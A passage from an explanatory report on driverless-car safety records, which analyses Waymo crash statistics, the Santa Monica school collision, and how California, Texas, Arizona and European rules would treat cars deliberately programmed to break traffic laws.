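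But the model covers only what happens after someone else does something surprising. In Waymo's scenarios, it is always another driver who runs the red light. A car could outperform the model in every test and still roll through stop signs, so we can't use this benchmark to decide whether a driverless car should copy that habit.

### The child in Santa Monica

The same gap caused an argument in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 in the morning, the Waymo had dropped off a passenger at the school and was driving away empty at 17 mph. It was in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the road from behind the large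 SUV in front of that car. She reported minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car braked hard as soon as the girl began to emerge, and had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrated its system's "material safety benefit".

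Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that this comparison measures how fast the car reacted once the girl was visible, but not whether it should already have been driving more cautiously. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the memo that opened a federal investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Koopman argues that a careful and competent driver would have seen all this and slowed down. He also told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

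A rough calculation supports him. Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes more distance than stopping from 15 mph (17² − 6² = 253, while 15² = 225). This suggests that if the Waymo had been driving 2 mph slower, at the limit of the 15 mph zone it had just left, and had braked equally hard from the same spot, it would have stopped before reaching her. The calculation assumes steady braking and relies on Waymo's rounded speeds.

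Waymo's comparison is still informative. If a human had also been driving at 17 mph, the girl would probably have been hurt much worse. A careful person reacts more slowly than the car, and would probably have had to drive at well under 15 mph to miss her. The comparison is weak because it assumes that an attentive human would have been driving at 17 mph, and the model includes no evidence on that.

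It isn't clear yet how cautious the car should have been. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video to show what the child was doing before emerging. The NTSB has video from the car and from a school camera, but it had not determined a cause when it published its preliminary account in March.

Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes the careful and competent driver as a stronger standard than the attentive one. That is true for behavior before a hazard appears. Once the hazard is visible, Waymo's model of an attentive driver is probably harder to beat, because a careful person may be glancing at a mirror. A regulator could reasonably require a driverless car to meet both standards.

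The car in Santa Monica was driving 8 mph below the speed limit, so if Koopman is right, it was driving legally but not carefully. That doesn't support breaking the rules, though, because Koopman's careful driver slows down more than the law requires, and rolling through a stop sign means slowing down less.

### Why beating the average doesn't justify a habit

If a driverless car had two crashes per million miles and rolling through stop signs raised that to 2.1, it would still crash far less often than the average human driver (4.06) or a sober one (3.69). But the habit would cause about ten more crashes a year in a fleet that drives two million miles a week. Judging a habit means comparing the same car with and without it, so the human benchmark is irrelevant.

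A total crash rate can hide a bad habit because it combines crashes from every cause. Most of a driverless car's advantage might come from never being drunk or looking at a phone. If so, the total will still look good even if the company lets the car roll through stop signs.

The company's one good reply is that rolling could make the service quicker and so attract people who would otherwise drive themselves. Each million miles taken over from average drivers prevents 2.06 crashes if the cars stop at every sign, and 1.96 if they roll. Rolling would therefore reduce total crashes if it led the cars to take over at least 5% more of those miles. Saving two seconds at a stop sign seems unlikely to attract that many more.

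## What the crash record of driverless cars shows

Crash records can help test two arguments for driving like a human: that cautious cars get hit from behind, and that a more human style has made Waymo's cars safer. A good overall crash rate can't justify a particular habit, however.

### The insurance institute's study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. It covered about 50 million miles driven by Waymos and about 222 billion driven by humans, excluding freeways.

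Driverless car companies and human drivers report crashes differently. Until June 2025, a federal order required the companies to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers leave around half of their crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

To make the comparison fair, Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 company reports and removed duplicates, leaving 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter of these, mostly because a human was driving, the car wasn't on a public road, or the event didn't count as a crash. For the remaining 736, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car hadn't carried expensive sensors. They answered "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79, and counted both.

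Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those 159 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The screening depended on judgement and on the companies' own accounts, but its results correlated well with police involvement. The reports mentioned police in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

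Waymo's cars had 0.28 crashes that injured someone per million miles, 81% below the human rate of 1.49. Waymo's rate is based on 14 crashes. The severity of seven others was unknown, but if all seven had caused injuries, the rate would still have been about 72% lower. The cars also had an advantage unrelated to how they drive, because 31 of the 64 had nobody inside to hurt.

| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
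|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin data are too sparse to show much about the crash rate there. With two crashes in 555,000 miles, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

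The San Francisco result is harder to explain. The human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while the Waymos drove mainly in the dense city. Waymo (2025) also points out that police data in California miss many crashes that only damage property. This makes the human crash rate look lower than it is. For injury crashes, which police record more reliably, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate.

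### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities by June 2026. It focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, to avoid the problem of minor crashes. The human benchmark comes from police records for the same counties, again excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it toward the streets where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

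The table converts the published rates and percentages into approximate counts. The ranges are 95% intervals that account for chance variation in Waymo's count but not for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
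| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The benchmark creates more doubt than chance does. Without its correction for unreported crashes, the injury reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison is reassuring because it uses no such correction and doesn't depend on whether anyone is riding in the Waymo.

The adjustment for location matters most in San Francisco. Waymo expects human drivers there to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues counted 1.27 across the wider urban area. Unreported crashes explain only a small part of that gap. Most of it probably comes from comparing Waymos with people driving on the busiest streets. That comparison is reasonable, but the reported 90% reduction in San Francisco relies heavily on the adjustment being accurate.

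The serious-injury figure may also slightly overstate Waymo's safety. Waymo's count was three in December 2025 and still three six months and 100 million miles later. Human drivers would have added about 20 over that distance. Waymo classes a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report, so some recent crashes may be missing from the count.

Waymo also cites insurance research with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering about 25 million miles, in which its cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were nearly as large in a comparison with people driving recent car models. All of this evidence suggests that Waymo's cars crash much less than people do on the streets they serve. Analysts caution that Waymo mapped those city roads in advance (Quartz, 2026).

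### Crashes at junctions

Waymo's peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, published in 2025, sorted crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in 15 junction crashes with an injury, where human drivers would have had about 404. Such crashes make up 39% of the human total and 8% of Waymo's.

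Teoh and colleagues found a smaller reduction, 61%, in side-impact and angle crashes, which also happen away from junctions. Their count includes crashes without injuries and comes from a smaller sample, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully, and their safety advantage over human drivers is greatest at junctions, where stopping matters most. This is consistent with the case for obeying signals but doesn't prove it, because the cars also watch every direction at once and can brake for a human who runs a red light.

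The record on cyclists also matters, because most of the danger in rolling through a quiet stop sign comes from failing to notice someone. Teoh and colleagues counted three police-reportable crashes between driverless Waymos and cyclists. That rate is slightly above the human one, but with so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from a third of the human rate to more than three times it. Waymo's longer record has nine injury crashes with cyclists, against an expected 65. This is an encouraging sign that the cars detect cyclists well, but the cars were stopping at stop signs, so it doesn't show how safe they would be if they rolled through.

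### What other companies' records allow

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* reports that Waymo is the only major driverless-taxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. The other companies, including Tesla, must report crashes but not miles, so readers can't calculate their crash rates from those reports alone. For example, 20 crashes over 20 million miles would be one per million miles, a lower rate than Waymo's in the IIHS study, but the same 20 crashes over four million miles would be five per million, a higher rate than the average human driver's.

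Public data can't show whether Tesla's driverless taxis are safer or more dangerous than Waymo's. Crash data from Tesla's supervised cars is no substitute, because their drivers may have prevented many crashes.

The one partial comparison between companies suggests that their crash rates can differ widely. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) combined crash reports with the mileage companies had to file in California. It found that driverless cars from Cruise, General Motors' former taxi company, had crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's. Cruise's rate is a rough estimate because the company had reported only about 750,000 driverless miles. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in October 2023, after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

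Jang could include every company without knowing its mileage by comparing the mix of crashes instead of the crash rate. An AI model sorted 2,450 crash reports into the categories that the federal government uses for human crashes. Collisions in which one car turned across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. These results can't show that any company's cars crash less often, since one kind of crash can make up a smaller share because another kind is more common.

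### Whether cautious cars get hit from behind

In 2015, human drivers rear-ended Google's driverless cars in 12 of the cars' 16 minor crashes, according to Fortune. A high share of rear-end crashes doesn't mean a high rate of them per mile, though people still use figures like this to argue that overly careful cars cause crashes.

Teoh and colleagues' figures for two-vehicle crashes show the difference.

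| Two-vehicle rear-end crashes | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Being hit from behind, as a share of all crashes | 20% | 11% |
| Being hit from behind, per million miles | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead, per million miles | 0.04 | 0.43 |

Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers. Such crashes still made up almost twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes, because Waymo's rate of other crashes was even further below the human rate. Its cars almost never ran into the vehicle ahead, so they were the ones hit in 13 of their 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. Among human drivers, the split is always even, because each such crash has one driver who hits and one who is hit.

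The 40% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 13 crashes, and its 95% interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. The 91% reduction in hitting the vehicle ahead is clear even though it rests on just two crashes, because human drivers have this kind of crash much more often.

Waymo's larger record suggests that the true gap is small, at least for harder impacts. By June 2026 its cars had been in 88 front-to-rear crashes with an injury, compared with 169 expected for human drivers. Those totals include both the cars that hit and the cars that were hit. If human drivers were the ones hit in half of their crashes, that is about 85 crashes, and if Waymo's cars were still the ones hit in 13 out of 15, that is about 76. The same calculation for crashes that set off an airbag gives about 29 for Waymo and 28 for human drivers. So Waymo's cars are probably hit hard from behind about as often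 as human drivers are, or a little less, whereas Goodall found that earlier automated vehicles were hit from behind 4.8 times as often.

Jang similarly found that, in the more serious rear-end crashes across all the companies, the driverless car was hit from behind about eight times for every time it hit someone else. The ratio was much the same without the dominant company, though that left far fewer crashes. Jang warns that abrupt braking by driverless cars could distort this ratio by causing more drivers to hit them from behind. Driverless cars were stopped at impact no more often than human-driven ones, which Jang takes as a sign that this wasn't happening. That test isn't conclusive, because a car that brakes too sharply may still be moving when someone hits it.

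The IIHS data also give a rough upper limit on how many rear-end crashes rolling could prevent. If a Waymo comes to two stop signs per mile, as assumed earlier, the Waymos in the study made 100 million stops. Even if all 13 rear-end collisions had happened at stop signs because the driver behind expected the Waymo to roll, rolling would have prevented one crash per 7.7 million stops. Many of the collisions surely had other causes, so the benefit is small.

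### Before and after the change of style

The IIHS data end in December 2024, before Waymo's cars became noticeably more assertive, so the low crash rate in that study reflects their older, more polite driving style. That style may have annoyed passengers and other drivers, but the cars were already much safer than human drivers.

David Margines of Waymo said that driving more like humans had made the cars even safer. Waymo publishes running totals, so subtracting the December 2025 figures from the June 2026 ones gives a rough test of his claim. The number in brackets is the rate per million miles.

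| Waymo's crashes | To December 2025 (170.7 million miles) | Added by June 2026 (100.6 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 122 (0.71) | 61 (0.61) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 48 (0.28) | 32 (0.32) |
| Front-to-rear, with injury | 57 (0.33) | 31 (0.31) |
| At a junction, with injury | 10 (0.06) | 5 (0.05) |
| Pedestrian injured | 5 (0.03) | 2 (0.02) |

Injury crashes became slightly rarer per mile, while crashes that set off an airbag became slightly more common. Chance could easily explain both changes. If drivers found the new style easier to predict, the rate of rear-end crashes would be the most likely to fall, but it barely changed.

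This is also a poor test, because roughly 120 million of the miles in the middle column come from 2025, the year in which the style changed, and only about 50 million come from before it. An earlier total helps a little. EVMagz reports that by June 2025, after 96 million miles, Waymo's cars had 79% fewer airbag crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. A year later the figures were 82% and 95%. There is no sign that the cars became more dangerous overall, but the later totals include the earlier miles, which would partly hide any change.

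Other things changed at the same time. Waymo first included Atlanta in these totals in 2026, so some of Atlanta's 8.6 million miles may date from 2025, although excluding them gives almost the same injury rate (0.59). Mileage in Austin nearly doubled. The human benchmark for injury crashes fell from 3.90 to 3.77 per million miles, which suggests that the cars had spread to somewhat safer streets or that Waymo had revised its estimates. Waymo also released new software and offered freeway trips. The comparison excludes freeways, but offering these trips may have changed which local streets the cars used.

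The rules for reporting minor crashes also changed in June 2025. Companies no longer have to report a crash that causes only property damage of $1,000 or less if another car hit theirs. They must still report it if their own car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Waymo says this makes its rate of minor crashes impossible to compare with that of human drivers. It also makes the rate hard to compare before and after the change, which matters because a bolder driving style might affect minor crashes first.

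The remaining figures are enough to detect only a large effect. If the assertive style raised injury crashes by a tenth, it would add about seven crashes over the 100.6 million miles, but chance alone commonly moves a count of this size by eight or nine in either direction. Waymo could learn much more by randomly assigning the old style to half its cars and the new style to the other half, in the same city and during the same months.

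The crash record neither supports nor undermines human-like driving. It is even less useful for judging whether cars should roll through signals, because Waymo says its cars still make full stops.

### What crash rates leave out

A driverless car can break the law without crashing, and crash rates don't count those violations. Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses in Austin in the autumn of 2025 without raising the company's crash rate. In *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, Turnbull (2026) mentions other Waymo cars that reportedly drove into an active crime scene or left passengers stranded in floodwater.

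Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a Waymo pulled out in front of a cyclist, who swerved and fell, the cyclist's injury wouldn't count. The comparison with human drivers is still fair, since police records don't list a human driver's untouched car either. But the omission matters when judging assertive driving, because an assertive car may force others to swerve to avoid it.

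Near misses could reveal a dangerous habit much sooner than crashes, since there are far more of them. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* describes videos of near misses that Waymo has released. In one, a pedestrian runs out from behind a parked car, and in another, a cyclist crosses against a red light. The cars did well in both, but Waymo chose which videos to show. A useful record would cover every near miss, including those that Waymo's cars caused.

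Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Driverless Waymos had none in 50 million miles, but an average human driver would have about a one-in-three chance of doing the same. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes. Even if Waymo's cars had been in only two, the difference would not be statistically significant. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it hasn't yet driven far enough to report deaths separately.

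## Who answers when a driverless car breaks a traffic law

Crash records miss most traffic violations, so it is up to the police, the regulator that issues the company's permit, or a court to hold the company responsible for them. All three built their procedures around human drivers.

### From a lapse to a policy

A person who rolls through a stop sign has usually given it little thought, and the law treats it as one minor offence by one driver. Before a company's cars can do the same by design, somebody has to propose it, engineers have to test it and a manager has to approve its release. The cars then repeat it thousands of times a day and log every crossing. From those records, an investigator could work out whether the company meant to break the law, how often its cars did so and what it knew about the danger, which hardly anyone could establish about a human driver's habits. The company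 also can't use a driver's usual excuses, such as being in a hurry or not thinking, because its engineers had months to consider the decision.

### What a California notice does

The officers who stopped a Waymo in San Bruno said they didn't issue a ticket because their citation books "don't have a box for 'robot'", according to Har's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn* (2025). Since July 2026, California police have been able to write up driverless cars for traffic violations under Assembly Bill 1777, which the state passed in 2024, and rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026.

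In California, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". It records the alleged violation, the time and place, the licence plate, and confirmation that the automated system was on. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous. The DMV can then ask for video, sensor data and the braking and steering commands. A company that fails to send a notice in time may have its permit restricted or lose it, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

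The DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that police could now "cite" companies, but the notice police issue carries no fine and is closer to a formal complaint. Under the California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, the notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest it. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, says it is unclear what the DMV will do with a notice, if anything. After a traffic stop, the officer doesn't have to send the DMV a copy, so the agency relies on the company to report itself. There doesn't seem to be a public count of notices yet, so it is hard to judge how well the system works.

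Phil Ting, the former legislator who wrote the bill, originally wanted ordinary tickets, but he says the courts didn't know how to handle them (KJZZ, *California will be able to cite autonomous vehicles for traffic violations*, 2026). Jasperson (2024), writing for the Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts, told legislators that traffic penalties suit individuals. A court can suspend a person's driving licence or take money from their wages, but a company has no licence or wages. The council also feared that companies would overlook the tickets and leave the fines unpaid. It dropped its opposition after legislators removed the courts from the process.

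The worry about unpaid fines isn't very convincing, because a state that can withdraw a company's permit can use that power to collect them. Jasperson's better argument, that a traffic court is a slow way to tell engineers about a fault, assumes that the violation is a fault. He writes in his letter that these infractions happen because vehicles malfunction, and Ting likewise describes the notice as a way to get software corrected across a whole fleet. A notice is useful when a car has misread a sign, but a company that had decided to let its cars roll through red lights would learn nothing from it.

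Deliberately rolling through a red light would conflict with the permit rules instead. Before deploying its cars, a company must certify to the California DMV that it has designed them to obey the Vehicle Code and local traffic rules, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the people inside or other road users. The exception would cover a swerve across a double yellow line to avoid a pedestrian. It is broader than the one D'Amato and colleagues propose, because it doesn't require an imminent collision, but it doesn't mention saving time.

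The company might reply that rolling prevents rear-end crashes. Figures from Teoh and colleagues suggest that it would prevent at most about one such crash per 7.7 million stops, so the company would struggle to show that rolling was necessary for safety. If the company certified compliance anyway, the DMV could suspend its permit for submitting misleading information.

### Texas and Arizona can ticket the company

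Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, the automated driving system counts as the vehicle's operator, but the ticket goes to the company that holds the state's authorization, or otherwise to the car's owner. Similarly, under the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, whoever files the required statement for a driverless car may receive a citation if the car breaks traffic law.

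Police don't always use that power. Phoenix officers pulled over a Waymo in 2024 but didn't ticket it. According to the dispatch record, they were unable to cite a computer. TechYes reports that a police spokesperson had called ticketing the company "not feasible" earlier that year, although Arizona law allowed it.

Since 28 May 2026, any company running driverless cars commercially in Texas has needed a state authorization. The Texas DMV can suspend or restrict that authorization over a car's driving only if the car isn't in safe condition and has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury. It first gives the company a reasonable period to fix the problem. The Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* says that the department is unlikely to act in less serious cases and that it leaves ordinary traffic enforcement to the police.

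Texas can fine companies but has narrow powers over their permits, while California has no fines and relies on its broad permit powers. A company whose cars rolled through empty all-way stops at walking pace would probably never reach the Texas threshold, so it would face only tickets. The wording of the authorization might not prevent this either. In Texas, as in Arizona, the company states that its car is *capable* of obeying traffic law, which, read literally, covers a car that could stop but is programmed to roll. California leaves less room for this because it requires the company to design the car to comply.

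When a driverless car breaks the law by mistake, the California approach may be more useful. In May 2026 a bystander filmed a Waymo creeping into a Dallas junction and then driving through the red light. Nobody was hurt. According to The Dallas Express' *Waymo self-driving car red light violation caught on camera in Dallas*, Waymo said the signal looked "heavily dimmed" from the car's lane and that the company was working on the problem. A fine would have given Waymo little extra reason to fix this, but a notice would at least have alerted a regulator that could ask for the sensor data and look for other dim signals.

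Texas law also provides a way to get what Kornhauser wants. The state's Public Safety Commission can exempt automated vehicles from a particular traffic law if it determines that doing so "will not cause a risk to public safety". Few exemptions could meet that standard if it is read literally, because even a careful roll adds some risk. But a company that thinks its cars should roll could apply for an exemption, publish its evidence and let the commission decide.

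### When a violation becomes a safety defect

NHTSA regulates vehicles rather than ticketing drivers, and when software does the driving, the way the car drives is part of the vehicle. This is why Tesla had to recall its rolling-stop function in 2022, although a human who drove the same way would have faced only a ticket. The recall Waymo filed with NHTSA over freeway construction zones also concerned a driving decision.

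A recall doesn't depend on a police officer seeing the violation, and it covers every car with the faulty software. The company has to provide a remedy, so it can't pay to keep the behaviour. NHTSA can also act before anyone is injured, as Tesla's recall showed. But a recall doesn't solve the problem if the remedy fails, and Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses after the company's recall.

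While a federal recall of a company's driving system remains open, the California DMV may immediately suspend the affected cars. A company that programmed its whole fleet to roll through red lights would therefore risk a recall and a suspension as well as tickets.

### Duties in Britain, Germany and the UN rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which sets the careful and competent standard, also requires a self-driving car to travel legally, which it defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. That definition allows for occasional mistakes. A planned violation would be much harder to fit within it, because a car that rolls through red lights whenever the junction is clear is certain to commit infractions.

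Germany's Road Traffic Act is stricter about planned exceptions. A driverless car must be able to follow the traffic rules by itself. If it could continue only by breaking one, it must put itself in a safe state, normally by stopping, and suggest a way forward to a human called the technical supervisor. Behind the delivery truck, a German car would wait and ask the supervisor whether it could cross the line. A stop sign would never trigger this procedure, because the car can always continue lawfully by stopping first.

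The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 requires manufacturers to show that their cars comply with traffic rules, which still differ from country to country. A car that lawfully turns right on red in California would have to wait for green in most of Europe. None of these laws allows a company to break a rule just because local drivers break it.

### Whether a fine is just a price

Suppose a driverless taxi earns $30 an hour, so that the two seconds it saves by rolling are worth about 1.7 cents, and suppose a ticket costs $250. Rolling pays whenever

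value of the time saved > chance of a ticket × fine

With these figures, the fine deters the company only if police ticket more than one roll in 15,000. A person who rolled through ten stop signs a day would take about four years to reach 15,000 rolls. The fleet imagined earlier, with 52 million suitable stops a year, would have to receive about 3,500 tickets a year before rolling became unprofitable.

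Waymo already gets more tickets than that for parking. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports 4,178 in San Francisco in 2025 and almost as many in 2026 by mid-July, with fines totaling $957,008. If the fleet averaged 1,000 cars, that is about $1.70 per car per day, which a taxi business can easily afford. In Austin, the cars got 83 parking citations, 64 of them involving tow-away zones. The Next Web takes this as a sign that every car is repeating the same mistake.

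These figures show that a large number of small fines can leave a fleet's behaviour largely unchanged. They don't prove that Waymo treats fines as a cost of doing business, since the company says it is learning from the tickets and a taxi sometimes has nowhere legal to stop. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in March that the Austin school district's police had issued Waymo 25 tickets since the previous August, and that the company had paid each one on time. A larger fine might not have helped much, because Waymo was already trying to stop its cars from passing school buses but didn't have a software fix that worked.

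According to the California State Assembly briefing, a human driver who keeps getting tickets for moving violations eventually loses their licence. A company that pays its fines promptly faces no such limit unless a regulator counts the violations and acts on them. A legislature could raise the fine with each repeat violation. It could also use the cars' logs to charge for every roll, and two cents per roll would be enough to cancel the company's gain. But that would amount to selling permission to roll, and two cents may not account for the danger to people on the crosswalk.

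Losing a permit is a much stronger threat, because it stops the company from earning anything. California rarely carried it out in the past because it was so drastic. Until April 2026, the DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit, and the Assembly briefing lists just two companies it had acted against. When cars from one of them, Cruise, were blocking emergency crews in 2023, the DMV instead got the company to agree to halve its fleet. It revoked the permit only after a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian and the company had allegedly shown officials a video that stopped before the dragging.

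The new rules let the DMV limit how many cars a company runs and where, when and in what weather they drive. The DMV can also require a person on board. It used these powers in November 2026 to keep Waymo off the freeways, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The company can have a restriction lifted by submitting data showing it has fixed the problem. This seems the best remedy for a programmed violation, because the company loses money as long as the behaviour continues and gains nothing by paying quickly.

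### Holding the software to a human's duty of care

Someone injured by a car that rolls through a red light could also sue. A court might ask whether the software was badly designed, which would usually require expensive experts and access to the company's code. It could instead judge the software as it would a human driver, and make the company pay if a reasonably careful person would not have driven that way. The injured person would then need to prove only what the car did, without explaining why the software did it.

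This would simplify claims and prevent a company from escaping blame by pointing to its fleet's excellent average safety record. A cyclist hit at a stop sign is owed care at that junction, regardless of how many other cyclists the fleet has avoided.

A human standard may be too lenient for a machine. A car that can see in every direction and react in 0.3 seconds might avoid a collision that no careful person could, yet a court using this test would excuse it for crashing. Jurors who roll through stop signs themselves might also think the car acted reasonably, although breaking a traffic law generally counts against a driver in court. Companies could fairly complain that different juries would reach different verdicts about the same software. And a lawsuit comes only after somebody has been hurt, so a company's cars could break the law for years before the first claim. The duty of care is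 therefore a good way to compensate victims, but it can't replace a regulator that acts earlier.

### Whether police tolerance should extend to fleets

Police let most rolling stops go. If an officer watches nine drivers roll through a junction and pulls over only the tenth car because it is a Waymo, the company can reasonably call that unfair. Its car may have had a better view than any of the nine drivers and posed less danger. The Texas DMV says roadside enforcement should work the same way for automated and human-driven vehicles, and state law forbids Texas agencies from adopting regulations that discriminate against automated ones.

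Human drivers also complain that driverless fleets are already treated too leniently. In California, a person who makes an illegal U-turn can get a fine and a mark on their record, while a company whose car makes the same turn gets a notice with no penalty.

Police are lenient with human drivers because they can't stop everyone, they can see when a driver has been careful, and they know that people slip up and that a fine can hurt someone on a low income. The first two reasons could also apply to a driverless car, but the others mostly don't. Letting a person off affects that person's driving, whereas routinely letting a company off would allow every car in its fleet to roll through every suitable stop sign in the city. A police officer, who sees only one car, has neither the authority nor the data to make that decision.

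It would be fair to treat an isolated mistake by a driverless car as leniently as a person's, provided the company reports it and corrects the software. A planned violation does not merit the same leniency. If nine drivers in ten roll through a junction safely, that may be a good reason to replace its stop signs with yield signs, which would benefit the human drivers too.
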